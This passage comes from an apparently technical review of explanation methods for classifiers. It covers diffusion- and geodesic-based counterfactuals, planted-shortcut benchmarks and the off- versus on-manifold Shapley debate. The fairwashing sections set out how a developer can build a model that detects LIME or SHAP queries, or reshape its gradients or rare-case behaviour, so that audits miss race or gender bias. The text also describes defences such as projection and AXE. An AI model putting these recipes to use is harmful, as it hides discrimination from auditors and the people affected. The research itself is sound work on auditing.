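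The researchers also tested whether the changes would change the predictions of simpler classifiers. They trained support vector machines on the same three datasets, with accuracies of 92% on digits, 85% on portraits and 70% on X-rays. These classifiers assigned the counterfactuals to the target class significantly more often than the adversarial examples. The ten real images most similar to each counterfactual also belonged to the target class more often than those most similar to each adversarial example. The researchers then compared how well two autoencoders, one trained only on the target class and the other only on the original class, reproduced an altered image. The ratio of their errors, which is lower for images more typical of the target class, was 1.16 for unaltered portraits, 1.14 for adversarial ones and 0.81 for counterfactual ones.

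These tests show that the changes are real evidence of the target class, but not that the network used that evidence. Suppose the X-ray network had relied on a hospital's mark in the corner of the image. A faithful counterfactual would add or remove the mark, exposing this fault. But it would fail the test, because a support vector machine that ignored the mark would not change its prediction.

The method also works for networks that output a number. Dombrowski and colleagues used one that counts pedestrians in a shopping mall. When they raised its count by searching through codes, pedestrians appeared in the picture. When they searched through pixels, the network marked heads where nobody stood. A second counting network gave similar counts for the pictures made by searching through codes, but not for those made by searching through pixels.

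### Filtering an attack through a diffusion model

Flows need a lot of memory because each layer has as many values as the image. Diffusion models scale better, and *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) uses one. Its method, ACE, attacks the pixels instead of searching through codes, and places the diffusion model between the image and the classifier.

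A diffusion model learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise. At noise level *t*, an image *x*₀ becomes

*xₜ* = √ᾱₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε,

where ε is random noise and ᾱₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as *t* rises. ACE adds noise to the altered image *x′* up to a low level τ, and the diffusion model then removes it step by step. If *F*(*x′*) is the result and *y′* the target class, the search minimises

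loss(*f*(*F*(*x′*)), *y′*) + λ · *d*(*x′*, *x*).

A standard gradient attack performs this search with no fixed size limit. Faint calculated noise no longer helps much, because the denoising removes it before the image reaches the classifier. The gradient passes back through the denoising steps, so the attack builds up changes that survive denoising, such as a different mouth. The noise level τ has to be low, because denoising an image with too much noise would produce a different face. For CelebA, Jeanneret and colleagues used 5 of 50 steps.

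Denoising can also change features irrelevant to the decision, such as hairstyle when the decision is whether someone is smiling. A second stage therefore marks the regions that changed most and restores the rest. At each step of a new round of denoising, it replaces everything outside the marked regions with the same areas from an equally noisy copy of the original photograph, so the two parts blend.

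The table compares ACE with DiME, an earlier method that uses the classifier to steer the diffusion model's sampling. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much the altered images differ statistically from real ones, using features extracted by a standard image network. Lower is better in every row except face similarity.

| CelebA portraits | DiME, smile | ACE, smile | DiME, age | ACE, age |
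|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 3.17 | 1.27 | 4.15 | 1.45 |
| FID against different photographs | 4.89 | 3.97 | 5.89 | 4.12 |
| Face similarity to the original | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Number of facial attributes changed | 3.72 | 2.94 | 3.13 | 3.20 |

Jeanneret and colleagues added the measure in the second row because ordinary FID gives better scores to methods that leave most pixels unchanged. It compares the altered images with photographs that were not used as originals. On a high-resolution version of CelebA, this raised ACE's score for smiles from 3.2 to 20.2. None of the measures in the four rows uses the classifier that the counterfactuals are meant to explain. COUT does, by tracking how the classifier's probabilities shift from the original class to the target. On the high-resolution portraits, DiME had better COUT scores for both attributes.

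ACE was less successful on ImageNet. When switching between zebras and sorrel horses, it changed the classifier's decision for only 47% or 81% of images, depending on which distance it penalised. Jeanneret and colleagues suggest that the classifier also uses the surroundings, which a small edit to the animal leaves in place. Even on portraits, the changes depended partly on the filter used in the search. The success rate for smile images fell from 99.97% to 93.37% when they produced the final images with all the denoising steps instead of the coarse version from the search.

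Their most direct evidence about a classifier came from real photographs. Many counterfactuals had turned "young" into "old" by adding a frown, so they photographed someone before and after frowning, and the classifier's decision changed. Other counterfactuals suggested that the classifier treats high cheekbones and red cheeks as signs of a smile. It did label an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up raised its confidence. These are single cases, but they test the explanations without relying on generated images.

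Some other diffusion methods for ordinary classifiers use gradients from an adversarially trained network. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) avoids this by using a feature attribution to choose the region to edit and by discarding part of the adversarial gradient.

### Searching for a path

Restricting the search to generated images does not guarantee an explanation, because on-manifold adversarial examples exist. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why searches through codes go wrong. First, equal steps in code space can have very unequal effects on the image, so a search that treats the space as flat can end at an implausible picture. Second, a search that follows the local gradient stops at the first place where the decision changes, which may be a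 small region where the classifier is wrong. Third, a powerful generator can produce many subtle variations, some of which exploit weaknesses in the classifier or the distance measure.

Zaher and colleagues define the manifold as the set of images the generator can produce, and no search through codes can leave that set. Yet they use "off-manifold" for images the generator can produce that don't resemble real data. Dombrowski and colleagues proved the search safe by assuming a nearly perfect generative model. Zaher and colleagues ran it on StyleGAN2, a GAN that can produce such unrealistic images, so the failures they report don't contradict the proof.

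Their remedy is a distance based on an adversarially trained network, whose internal features respond less to faint noise. Let *hₖ*(*x*) be the output of the network's *k*-th chosen layer and *Nₖ* the number of values in it. A small step in code space counts as long if it changes these outputs a lot. The search then adjusts a whole path of codes *z*₀, …, *z_T* from the original image to the counterfactual, using the energy

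*E* = ½ Σᵢ Σₖ (*T*/*Nₖ*) · ‖*hₖ*(*g*(*zᵢ₊₁*)) − *hₖ*(*g*(*zᵢ*))‖².

Squaring the steps penalises large jumps, so the path with the lowest energy is short and changes at an even pace. On a curved surface, such a path is called a geodesic. The search has two phases:

1. Encode the original image and a real image from the target class, such as a cat and a dog. Hold both ends fixed and lower the energy of the path between them for 200 steps.
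2. Release the dog's end and minimise *E* + λ · loss(*f*(*g*(*z_T*)), *y′*) for 300 steps, raising λ every 50. At each of these intervals, cut the path back to the point nearest the original that the classifier already labels "dog", and add new points to restore its length.

Earlier searches start at the cat image and stop when the model's decision changes. This one starts at a real dog image and moves towards the cat image while the decision stays "dog", so it is less likely to end in a small region of misclassified images near the original.

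The table gives the results for animal photographs. The plain code search is the method of Dombrowski and colleagues, and the next two methods use distances derived from pixels and from the explained classifier's features, respectively. The "semantic margin" is positive if a counterfactual is closer to real images of the target class than to those of other classes, as measured with a different robust network.

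| Search | Pixel distance (L2) | Distance in robust features | FID | FID with a robust network | Semantic margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes, with a pixel-distance penalty | 0.73 | 2.70 | 18.5 | 50.1 | −0.48 |
| Codes, plain | 1.49 | 2.90 | 23.5 | 46.7 | −0.14 |
| Codes, pixel-based metric | 1.32 | 1.85 | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.03 |
| Codes, classifier-based metric | 1.45 | 1.75 | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.05 |
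| Path, robust features | 1.14 | 0.31 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.74 |

All five searches changed the decision in 92% to 98% of cases, so the success rate is little help in judging their quality. The search with the pixel penalty stayed closest in pixels but had the lowest semantic margin. The path search took 3.4 minutes per image, compared with 1.6 for the plain search. The choice of starting dog mattered little. Counterfactuals from 15 runs with different starting dogs differed from one another about a fifth as much as two random dogs do.

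Several of these measures use robust features, as the path search does, so they favour it. Zaher and colleagues computed them with separate networks, which reduces this bias but does not remove it, because robust networks tend to share features. The search's lead on ordinary FID is stronger evidence. The size of the semantic margin is less certain, because a later comparison reports 0.42 for what appears to be the same setup.

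Using a robust classifier also helped the plain search, improving FID measured with a robust network from 39.7 to 16.6. The path search on an ordinary classifier did better still, scoring 9.4. They warn that their distance depends on the robust network's training data, ImageNet, and may not be meaningful for images very different from those.

### Is the picture about the classifier or the generator?

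In every method so far, a second model shapes the altered image, so the image may reflect what that model learned. The path search doesn't use the classifier in its first phase, and in the second it uses the classifier only at the end of the path. The generator and the robust network determine most of the rest. Zaher and colleagues applied the search to two classifiers with different designs, and for both it mainly changed the animals' ears, muzzles and fur. Perhaps both classifiers use those features, or perhaps any path from a cat to a dog has to change them.

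The generator can add changes that the classifier ignores. In CelebA, blond hair tends to occur with make-up and female faces, so a generator may change all three together, and a viewer cannot tell which one affected the classifier's output. Reverting each change separately and rerunning the classifier would show this.

Omissions are harder to detect because nothing in the picture shows what was left out. In the 100-coordinate example with slight noise, suppose that the last 99 weights are 10 instead of 1. Starting from (2, 0, …, 0), the search through codes lowers the first coordinate to about 1 and each of the others by 0.001, a tenth of their normal variation. Anyone looking at the result would notice only the first change, but it accounts for just half of the effect, and making that change alone would leave the decision the same. The counterfactual is realistic and changes the classifier's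 decision, but a viewer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the first coordinate was solely responsible.

A flow loses no information. Every image has a code, so the flow can produce any image. But the example above also uses a flow, so this doesn't remove the problem. The real classifier evaluates the final image, so the change of decision is a fact about the classifier, however the image was produced. But this shows only that all the changes together were enough to change the decision.

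*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) takes the more radical approach of dropping the separate generator, and it prioritizes faithfulness over plausibility. Its search lowers the counterfactual's energy, a quantity computed from the classifier that is low for inputs the classifier treats as typical. The result looks plausible only if the classifier has learned what plausible data look like, so an implausible picture reveals something about the classifier that a generator would have hidden by making the picture look realistic. A standard image network confidently classifies slightly altered static, so for such a network this approach would probably return noise. The noise would be faithful to the network but wouldn't show how it treats real photographs.

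### Tests with planted shortcuts

If researchers know what a classifier relies on, they can check whether the counterfactuals reveal it. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, trained networks on data with built-in shortcuts. In one dataset, a copyright tag in the corner of a portrait correlates with smiling. In another, called Square, the network should judge the brightness of a small square, but the brightness of the background correlates with it. In a third, all the tumour images come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another.

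They measured faithfulness in two ways. The first compares how often the counterfactuals change the dominant feature, such as the one that covers more pixels, with how often that feature really outweighs its competitor. The second, the non-adversarial rate, is the share of successful counterfactuals that also change the decision of a copy of the classifier, a new network trained from different starting weights to imitate it. A counterfactual that exploits an accident of the original weights should not change the copy's decision.

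A separate measure, gain, concerns usefulness: it asks whether the counterfactuals help to repair the classifier. A simulated user with perfect knowledge of the task inspects them. If a counterfactual changed only the shortcut, it goes into the training data with the original label, and the network trains again. Gain is the share of the network's errors that this removes:

gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / error rate before.

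Both accuracies come from test data without the shortcut. The table covers ACE, DiME, a faster version of DiME, and the researchers' own method, SCE. SCE also uses a diffusion model, but it follows the gradient of a smoothed imitation of the classifier until the real classifier changes its decision.

| | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-adversarial rate: smile, no planted shortcut | 98.0% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% |
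| Non-adversarial rate: smile with tag | 55.9% | 12.4% | 14.8% | 100.0% |
| Non-adversarial rate: Square | 100.0% | 28.4% | 36.7% | 96.1% |
| Non-adversarial rate: tumours | 29.2% | 44.6% | 60.0% | 100.0% |
| Gain: smile with tag | 37.8% | 3.0% | 8.3% | 69.6% |
| Gain: Square | 0.0% | 9.3% | −3.3% | 93.4% |
| Gain: tumours | 7.0% | −3.8% | 16.3% | 22.0% |

ACE and DiME did well on ordinary smiles, the usual benchmark for these methods, but much worse when there was a shortcut to find. (ACE's 100% on Square covers only the 3.4% of images for which it found a counterfactual.) The generator still helped. Without it, SCE's non-adversarial rate on Square fell from 96.1% to 41.4%, and its gain from 93.4% to 32.8%. Without smoothing, SCE found counterfactuals for only 2% of images. This suggests that staying near the manifold helps to reveal a fault but is not enough on its own.

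The non-adversarial rate has two weaknesses as a measure of faithfulness. First, it may favour SCE, because SCE finds its changes with one imitation of the classifier and the test uses another. Second, it rewards changes that reflect the classifier's broad behaviour. A counterfactual can describe the classifier correctly and still fail the test if it exploits a quirk of the weights that really would reverse the decision. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) applies the same measure to explanations of graph classifiers, so these weaknesses matter beyond images.

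It is harder to score well on gain by accident. Gain also partly replaces user studies, of which Dombrowski and colleagues found only a few for generated counterfactuals, with 9 to 60 participants. Bender and colleagues argue that a simulated user makes the test repeatable and avoids rewarding explanations that merely match what people expect. But a simulated user with perfect knowledge cannot show whether a real person would notice the shortcut in the picture.

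*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the non-adversarial rate and gain can diverge. For a blond-hair classifier with a planted link to gender, a diffusion autoencoder had a non-adversarial rate of 95.4% but an average gain of only 5.0%. DiME had a rate of 19.9% and a gain of 16.0%, though from a single run. The researchers therefore treat the non-adversarial rate as necessary but not sufficient, and look at gain first. Gain also depends heavily on the setup. On Square, DiME's gain rose from 9.3% in the 2025 study to 69.1% in the 2026 one, while SCE's stayed at about 90%.

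Their own method, DiDAE, tries to avoid mixing several changes in one counterfactual. It describes an image by the features of a large pretrained vision model and breaks these into a dictionary of separate directions, such as one for railway tracks. It then moves the features along one direction at a time, to the edge of that direction's observed range, and decodes the result into an image. On Square, DiDAE produced about 48 counterfactuals per second, compared with 0.02 for SCE, but its gain was 77.0%, lower than SCE's 90.6%.

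DiDAE can also search for shortcuts that nobody planted. For each direction, it counts the images in which the edit changes the real classifier's decision and a second encoding confirms that the intended feature moved. On a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, it found graffiti, which earlier work had reported as a shortcut, and a view down a receding railway track, which was new. Bender and colleagues then retrained the classifier on counterfactuals in which only the track had changed. Its average accuracy across images with and without such tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, which supports the claim that the classifier had been using them. The search would miss any shortcut that is not in the dictionary or that the decoder cannot draw.

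## Models built to mislead: feature attributions that depend on unreal inputs

Researchers plant shortcuts in a classifier to test whether an explanation method finds them. A company whose model discriminates may instead want an explanation that makes the model look fair. *Fairwashing* (2019) named this practice, and later studies showed how to do it by exploiting the data manifold. Many feature attributions depend on how a model behaves on off-manifold inputs, so a developer can change the attributions while barely changing the model's decisions about real people.

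### How LIME and SHAP score features

LIME and SHAP are popular attribution methods that need no access to a model's internals. They query the model on altered copies of an input and infer from the outputs how much each feature mattered.

LIME fits a simple linear model *g* to the outputs:

minimise over *g*:  Σ π(*x*, *x′*) · (*f*(*x′*) − *g*(*x′*))² + Ω(*g*)

The sum runs over altered copies *x′* of the original input *x*. The weight π is larger for copies closer to *x*, and Ω grows with the number of features *g* uses. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. For a table of personal data, one can make the copies by adding random noise to every feature.

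SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's earnings among its players. Here the players are the features and the earnings are the model's output. Let *v*(*S*) be the output when only the features in the set *S* are known. With *n* features, feature *i* receives

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over all sets *S* that do not contain *i*. This is the average change in output from adding feature *i*, taken over every order in which one could add the features.

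Most models cannot run with features missing, so *v*(*S*) needs a rule for filling them in. The usual SHAP software keeps the features in *S* and takes the others from a set of background records, even if the combination is unrealistic. It might give a 19-year-old the employment history of a 60-year-old. If features are correlated, many of the resulting inputs are off-manifold.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, altered the records of criminal defendants as LIME does and plotted them with the originals. Even in two dimensions, the altered records were distributed very differently from the real ones. A model could therefore learn to tell the two apart and so detect attempts to explain it.

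### A model with two behaviours

Slack and colleagues imagine a company that must let customers and regulators query its model before deployment. The company wants to use a biased rule without LIME or SHAP revealing it. It can build a suitable model in three steps:

1. Alter each real record as LIME or SHAP would.
2. Train a detector to tell real records from altered ones.
3. Apply the biased rule to any input the detector classes as real, and a harmless rule to the rest.

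In the experiments, the biased rule used only race or gender, and the harmless rule used one or two decoy features. For two of the datasets, the decoys were made-up features unrelated to race. For the third, the decoy was the loan rate as a percentage of income. The table shows how often the protected feature was no longer ranked most important on records held out from training.

| Dataset | Records | Protected feature | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys |
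|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (defendants) | 6,172 | Race | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime (US communities) | 1,994 | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German Credit (loan applicants) | 1,000 | Gender | 91% | 85% | not tested |

For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, while the decoy feature's went from 0 to 0.42. SHAP was harder to fool completely because its attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output. This requirement tends to spread the credit over several features when no single one accounts for the difference.

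The attack on LIME worked once the detector's F1 score, which combines its misses and false alarms, was above about 0.8. The attack on SHAP began to work at about 0.45, but hiding race completely required a very accurate detector. A model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so running both methods gives an auditor some protection.

The models built to fool LIME agreed with the biased rule on every held-out record. Those built to fool SHAP agreed on 91% of records for COMPAS, 80% for German Credit and 75% for Communities and Crime. A model can disagree with the biased rule only when its detector misclassifies a real record as altered and the harmless rule is applied instead. If the two rules agree half the time by chance, a disagreement rate of 25% means the harmless rule classified about half of the communities. For those communities, an explanation that left out race was correct. The SHAP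 results therefore overstate how much discrimination the attack concealed.

The biased rules were also so extreme that anyone with real records could expose them by comparing decisions across races, without using an explanation method. The attack is more dangerous when an auditor has no such records and must rely on LIME or SHAP. *SHLIME* (2025) is one attempt to counter it.

### Changing the gradient without changing the decisions

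Gradient explanations do not query the model on altered records, but they have a similar weakness, because most of the directions they cover lead off the manifold. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, illustrate the problem with a bank that scores applicants using

0.9 · gender + 0.1 · income,

where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income is on a similar scale. The weights reveal the discrimination. Now the bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 40% of income. For every real applicant, 0.4 · income − taxes equals zero, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The new score is

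0.9 · gender + 400.1 · income − 1,000 · taxes.

Gender now looks negligible beside the two financial features. For a woman with an income of 1, multiplying each weight by its feature gives −0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −400 for taxes. The two financial contributions add up to only 0.1. Someone who knew to add them would uncover the trick, but in a model with thousands of features it may not be obvious which ones to combine.

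Anders and colleagues prove a general version for curved manifolds. For any classifier and any target explanation, another classifier exists that has exactly the same outputs on the data manifold and a gradient that matches the target in all directions normal to the manifold. The data don't determine this part of the gradient, just as they don't determine the unused weights in the geometric theory, so a developer can choose it.

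The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but not that a developer can find it. To look for one, Anders and colleagues trained a new network *g̃* to copy an original network *g* while producing a chosen explanation *h*\*:

minimise  Σ ‖*g*(*x*) − *g̃*(*x*)‖² + γ Σ ‖*h̃*(*x*) − *h*\*‖²

Here *h̃*(*x*) is the new network's explanation for image *x*, and γ sets how much weight the explanation gets relative to the outputs. The target explanation was a picture of the number 42. On handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, the new networks' explanations showed a recognisable 42, with a structural similarity to the target of about 0.8 (1 means identical). Accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single altered network could manipulate the explanations from three gradient-based methods, and the effect carried over to test images. Attackers can also alter the input instead of the model. In *EXIAA*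 (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025), faint changes to a photograph greatly alter its explanation but barely affect the predicted probabilities.

Anders and colleagues propose to fix this by projecting an explanation onto the tangent space, which keeps only the part that lies along the manifold. Two models that agree everywhere on the manifold then have the same projected gradient. In the bank example, gender can change on its own, but income and taxes can only change together. The projection turns both sets of weights into about 0.9 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes, so the discrimination is visible again.

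For images, the tangent space has to be estimated. Anders and colleagues used nearest neighbours for digits and clothing. CIFAR-10 images were too far apart for this, so they used an autoencoder, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They also trained networks to manipulate the projected explanations, with much less success. Unlike adversarial training, projection leaves the model unchanged.

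However, the projected explanation gives some credit to taxes, which the bank's original score did not use. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the explanation is for.

### Quality scores with the same weakness

An auditor who distrusts an explanation might check it with a quality score. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such scores can detect fairwashing. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly in different ways. A biased model and a version altered to fool LIME or SHAP belong to the same set if they make similar predictions about real people.

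They tested two common scores, both of which require running the model on altered inputs. PGI measures how much the output changes when the features an explanation ranks as important are altered, so higher is better. PGU does the same for the unimportant features, so lower is better. They repeated the attack by Slack and colleagues in ten versions, covering three datasets, two explanation methods and one or two decoys. For each version, they scored explanations that ranked the protected feature first and explanations that ranked a decoy first.

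PGI failed to rank the correct explanation as better in three of the ten cases, and PGU failed in seven. In PGI's failures, a decoy scored roughly five to eight times as high as the protected feature. In PGU's failures, the two scores were equal or less than 0.02 apart, so PGU mostly did not distinguish between the explanations. These results are unsurprising because the attack makes the model appear unbiased on altered inputs.

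The researchers' own score, AXE, uses only real records:

1. For each record, take the *n* features that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Find the *k* most similar records in the dataset, comparing only those features.
3. Predict the model's decision for the record from its decisions for those neighbours.
4. Report the share of predictions that match the model's actual decisions.

AXE rated the correct explanation higher in all ten cases. The protected feature alone predicted 95.5% to 100% of the decisions, compared with 68% to 77% for a decoy. This suggests that the altered models in this replication discriminated on nearly all real inputs, unlike some that Slack and colleagues built to fool SHAP.

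AXE measures how well a feature predicts the model's decisions, not whether the model uses that feature. If two features are always equal and the model uses only one of them, AXE gives both the same score. Rawal and colleagues accept this kind of result in principle, because they require explanations not to depend on off-manifold behaviour. Their experiment shows that AXE detects this attack, but the experiment cannot justify the requirement, which other researchers reject.

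### Two features that are always equal

The dispute is easiest to see in a model with two features that are always equal and have a mean of 0. The model, *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁, ignores the second feature. To calculate Shapley values for the input (1, 1), we need the model's output when some features are unknown.

There are two ways to fill in the unknown features. The off-manifold method draws them from the data without regard to the known ones. The on-manifold method draws them only from real cases that match the known ones:

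*v*_off(*S*) = average of *f*(*x*_S, *X*_rest) over all the data

*v*_on(*S*) = average of *f*(*X*) over data with *X*_S = *x*_S

| Known features | Off-manifold output | On-manifold output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only in the third row. If we know only that the second feature is 1, the off-manifold method fills in the first from the whole dataset, where it averages 0. The on-manifold method fills in a 1 because the two features are equal.

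A Shapley value here averages the effect of adding a feature first and adding it second. Off the manifold, the first feature raises the output by 1 in either position and the second has no effect, so their values are 1 and 0. On the manifold, whichever feature is added first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a value of one half.

The models *x*₂ and 1,000*x*₁ − 999*x*₂ make the same decisions about real inputs as *x*₁. The on-manifold values are one half each for all three models. The off-manifold values are 0 and 1 for *x*₂, and 1,000 and −999 for 1,000*x*₁ − 999*x*₂. The off-manifold values show which formula the model uses, while the on-manifold values depend only on what it does with real data. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two methods agree only if the features are independent. They conclude that every attribution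 method relies on assumptions and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a version of this example to argue for the off-manifold method. They consider it wrong to credit a feature that the model ignores. Their argument depends on the difference between observing and intervening. If we observe that *x*₂ is 1, we learn that *x*₁ is probably 1 too, but setting the model's second input to 1 doesn't change the first. They argue that a feature's relevance to the model should be the effect of setting its input, and that the expected output after such an intervention is *v*_off.

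This argument relies only on the fact that the model's inputs cause its output, so it does not require knowing how income, taxes or gender affect one another in the world. Janzing and colleagues point out that the original theory behind SHAP used the on-manifold definition, while the software used the off-manifold one as an easier approximation. They think the approximation was right all along, and that researchers who try to make it more faithful to the theory are making it worse.

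They also compared the methods on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone measurements of human activity. The off-manifold values had much smaller errors. But the "correct" contribution of each feature was its weight times its distance from the mean, which for a linear model is the off-manifold Shapley value by definition. The experiment therefore shows how much the two methods can differ, but not which definition is better.

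### The case for staying on the manifold

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) take the opposite position in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They argue that if two models treat all real data alike, their explanations should match. Otherwise a developer could hide a model's gender bias by making it reconstruct gender from other features instead of using it directly, even though its decisions stayed the same.

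To demonstrate this, they trained a network to predict from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when only the sex entry changed. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people, and its accuracy did not change. The new network's off-manifold value for sex was zero, but its on-manifold value was similar to the original's.

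This differs from the attack by Slack and colleagues, whose model used race on real inputs. In the census experiment, the off-manifold value correctly shows that changing the sex entry has almost no effect. The on-manifold value shows that the predictions still vary with sex, whichever features carry the information. The near-zero off-manifold value is misleading only if someone takes it as proof of fairness.

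Frye and colleagues also argue that off-manifold values can be wrong about ordinary models. They generated records with 20 features that normally agreed with one another. In 1% of the records, the first five features contradicted the rest, and a model learned to identify these outliers with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the highest values. Off-manifold explanations failed this test for a quarter of outliers when the data had little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. On-manifold explanations failed far less often.

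They attribute the errors to uncontrolled model behaviour off the manifold, but the model may have been behaving sensibly. Splicing two normal records together can produce a real contradiction between features. When it does, the off-manifold method compares an outlier with artificial outliers instead of with normal records. This is a strong objection to the method even when the model works perfectly.

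If a model's output approaches the true probability of a label *y*, then *v*_on(*S*) approaches *p*(*y* | *x*_S), the probability of the label given the known features. On-manifold values then also measure how much information each feature carries about the label. Frye and colleagues tested this with a model that predicted whether people had used LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible sets of features and measured how much each feature improved accuracy on average. The results agreed with the on-manifold values for the original model.

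### Estimating and manipulating on-manifold values

Calculating on-manifold values requires knowing how the missing features vary among people who match the known ones, which is difficult when there are many features. For example, if nobody else has exactly the same income, the only match is the person whose decision is being explained. If each of a person's feature values is unique, knowing any one of them determines the model's output for that person. All the features then receive the same Shapley value, regardless of how the model uses them.

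Frye and colleagues avoid exact matching by training either a generative model to fill in the missing inputs or a second network to predict the original model's output from partial inputs. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, prove that on a finite dataset, the ideal solution for the second network is the same as exact matching. A network that generalises to new records may avoid this outcome, but the training objective does not guarantee that it will.

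Yeh and colleagues also show that a developer can manipulate on-manifold values. The definition contains the probability of the missing features given the known ones:

*p*(*x′*_rest | *x*_S) = *p*(*x*_S, *x′*_rest) / *p*(*x*_S)

If the known combination *x*_S is rare, *v*_on(*S*) still gives the few matching people full weight, because it divides by the combination's small probability. A developer can therefore change *v*_on(*S*) by changing how the model treats those people, while barely affecting its overall accuracy. Models that behave identically on all real data do have identical on-manifold values, but in practice auditors see only a sample, and models that agree on 99% of it can still differ in rare cases.

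To test this, Yeh and colleagues trained a biased network on census data and altered its behaviour where data were rare. It still made the same predictions for over 99% of test records, but the off-manifold importance of sex became negative. The on-manifold importance was harder to manipulate but still fell by more than half, both when they sampled the missing features and when they used a second network, which they manipulated directly.

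They propose a compromise that weights the output for each spliced input by how probable that input is:

*v*(*S*) = *f*(*x*_S, *x′*_rest) · *p*(*x*_S, *x′*_rest),

where *x′* is a fixed reference input. Unrealistic inputs now count for little, and there is no division by a small probability. The same manipulation barely changed the importance of sex. But these values explain the output multiplied by the probability of the input, which is not the same as explaining the output.

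In a test on ImageNet, the off-manifold method and the compromise each did better at explaining the quantity they were designed for. Yeh and colleagues removed the pixels that each method ranked highest and measured the area under the curve of the remaining value, where lower is better. For the model's output alone, the off-manifold method scored 0.504 and the compromise 0.549. For output times probability, the off-manifold method scored 0.27 and the compromise 0.207.

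### Choosing a method by its purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither method is right in general. Off-manifold values are true to the model because they credit only the features it uses, while on-manifold values are true to the data because they respect the correlations among features. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy.

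Chen and colleagues recommend off-manifold Shapley values for advising someone who was refused a loan. They trained a linear model on data from LendingClub, a lending website, to predict whether borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each type of Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one by one, with their averages. The predicted risk fell much more when they followed the off-manifold ranking than the on-manifold one. On-manifold values assigned importance to some features that the model barely used, so changing those features had little effect.

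The test favours the off-manifold method, because both change one feature and leave the others fixed. A real applicant may be unable to do this. In the bank example, the altered score penalises taxes heavily, but an applicant cannot pay less tax without earning less. Good advice therefore also depends on how features affect one another in the world, which *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes into account. Its values match the off-manifold ones if a common cause makes two features move together, because changing one feature would not change the other, and match the on-manifold ones if each feature influences the other.

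In the two-feature example, suppose that changing *x*₂ in the world also changes *x*₁, but not the reverse. Setting *x*₂ to 1 then makes *x*₁ equal to 1, and each feature receives an attribution of one half, even though the model uses only *x*₁. If instead *x*₁ affects *x*₂, setting *x*₂ does not change *x*₁, and the attributions are 1 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂. An applicant who wants to change the decision needs to know which case applies, but cannot learn this from the model.

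In an audit for discrimination, off-manifold values can help show whether a model uses a protected feature, provided that the developer has not built the model to manipulate those values. On-manifold values are better suited to showing whether its decisions depend on that feature, directly or through other features. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using health data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, so its off-manifold value was zero, but it received on-manifold credit because it correlates with the inputs. On-manifold values could similarly reveal that a model depends indirectly on a protected feature that its developers left out. They do not show that the model discriminates because of that feature, since correlated features share credit even when only one of them matters. An auditor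 with real records should therefore also compare decisions between groups.

Debugging requires off-manifold values when the data might change. Suppose the tax rate in the bank example rises from 40% to 41%. The original score ignores taxes, so it stays the same. The altered score becomes 0.9 · gender − 9.9 · income, so a higher income now counts heavily against an applicant. Before the tax change, the two scores made identical decisions and had identical on-manifold explanations, and only the off-manifold weights revealed the fault. On-manifold values can be more useful for debugging a mistake on an ordinary record, as in the outlier experiment, because they compare the record with others that could occur.

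In science, the model is often just a means of learning about the data, and on-manifold values suit this purpose better. Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a linear model with the lasso, which tends to select one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. On-manifold values recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit across each group, including to genes the model left out.

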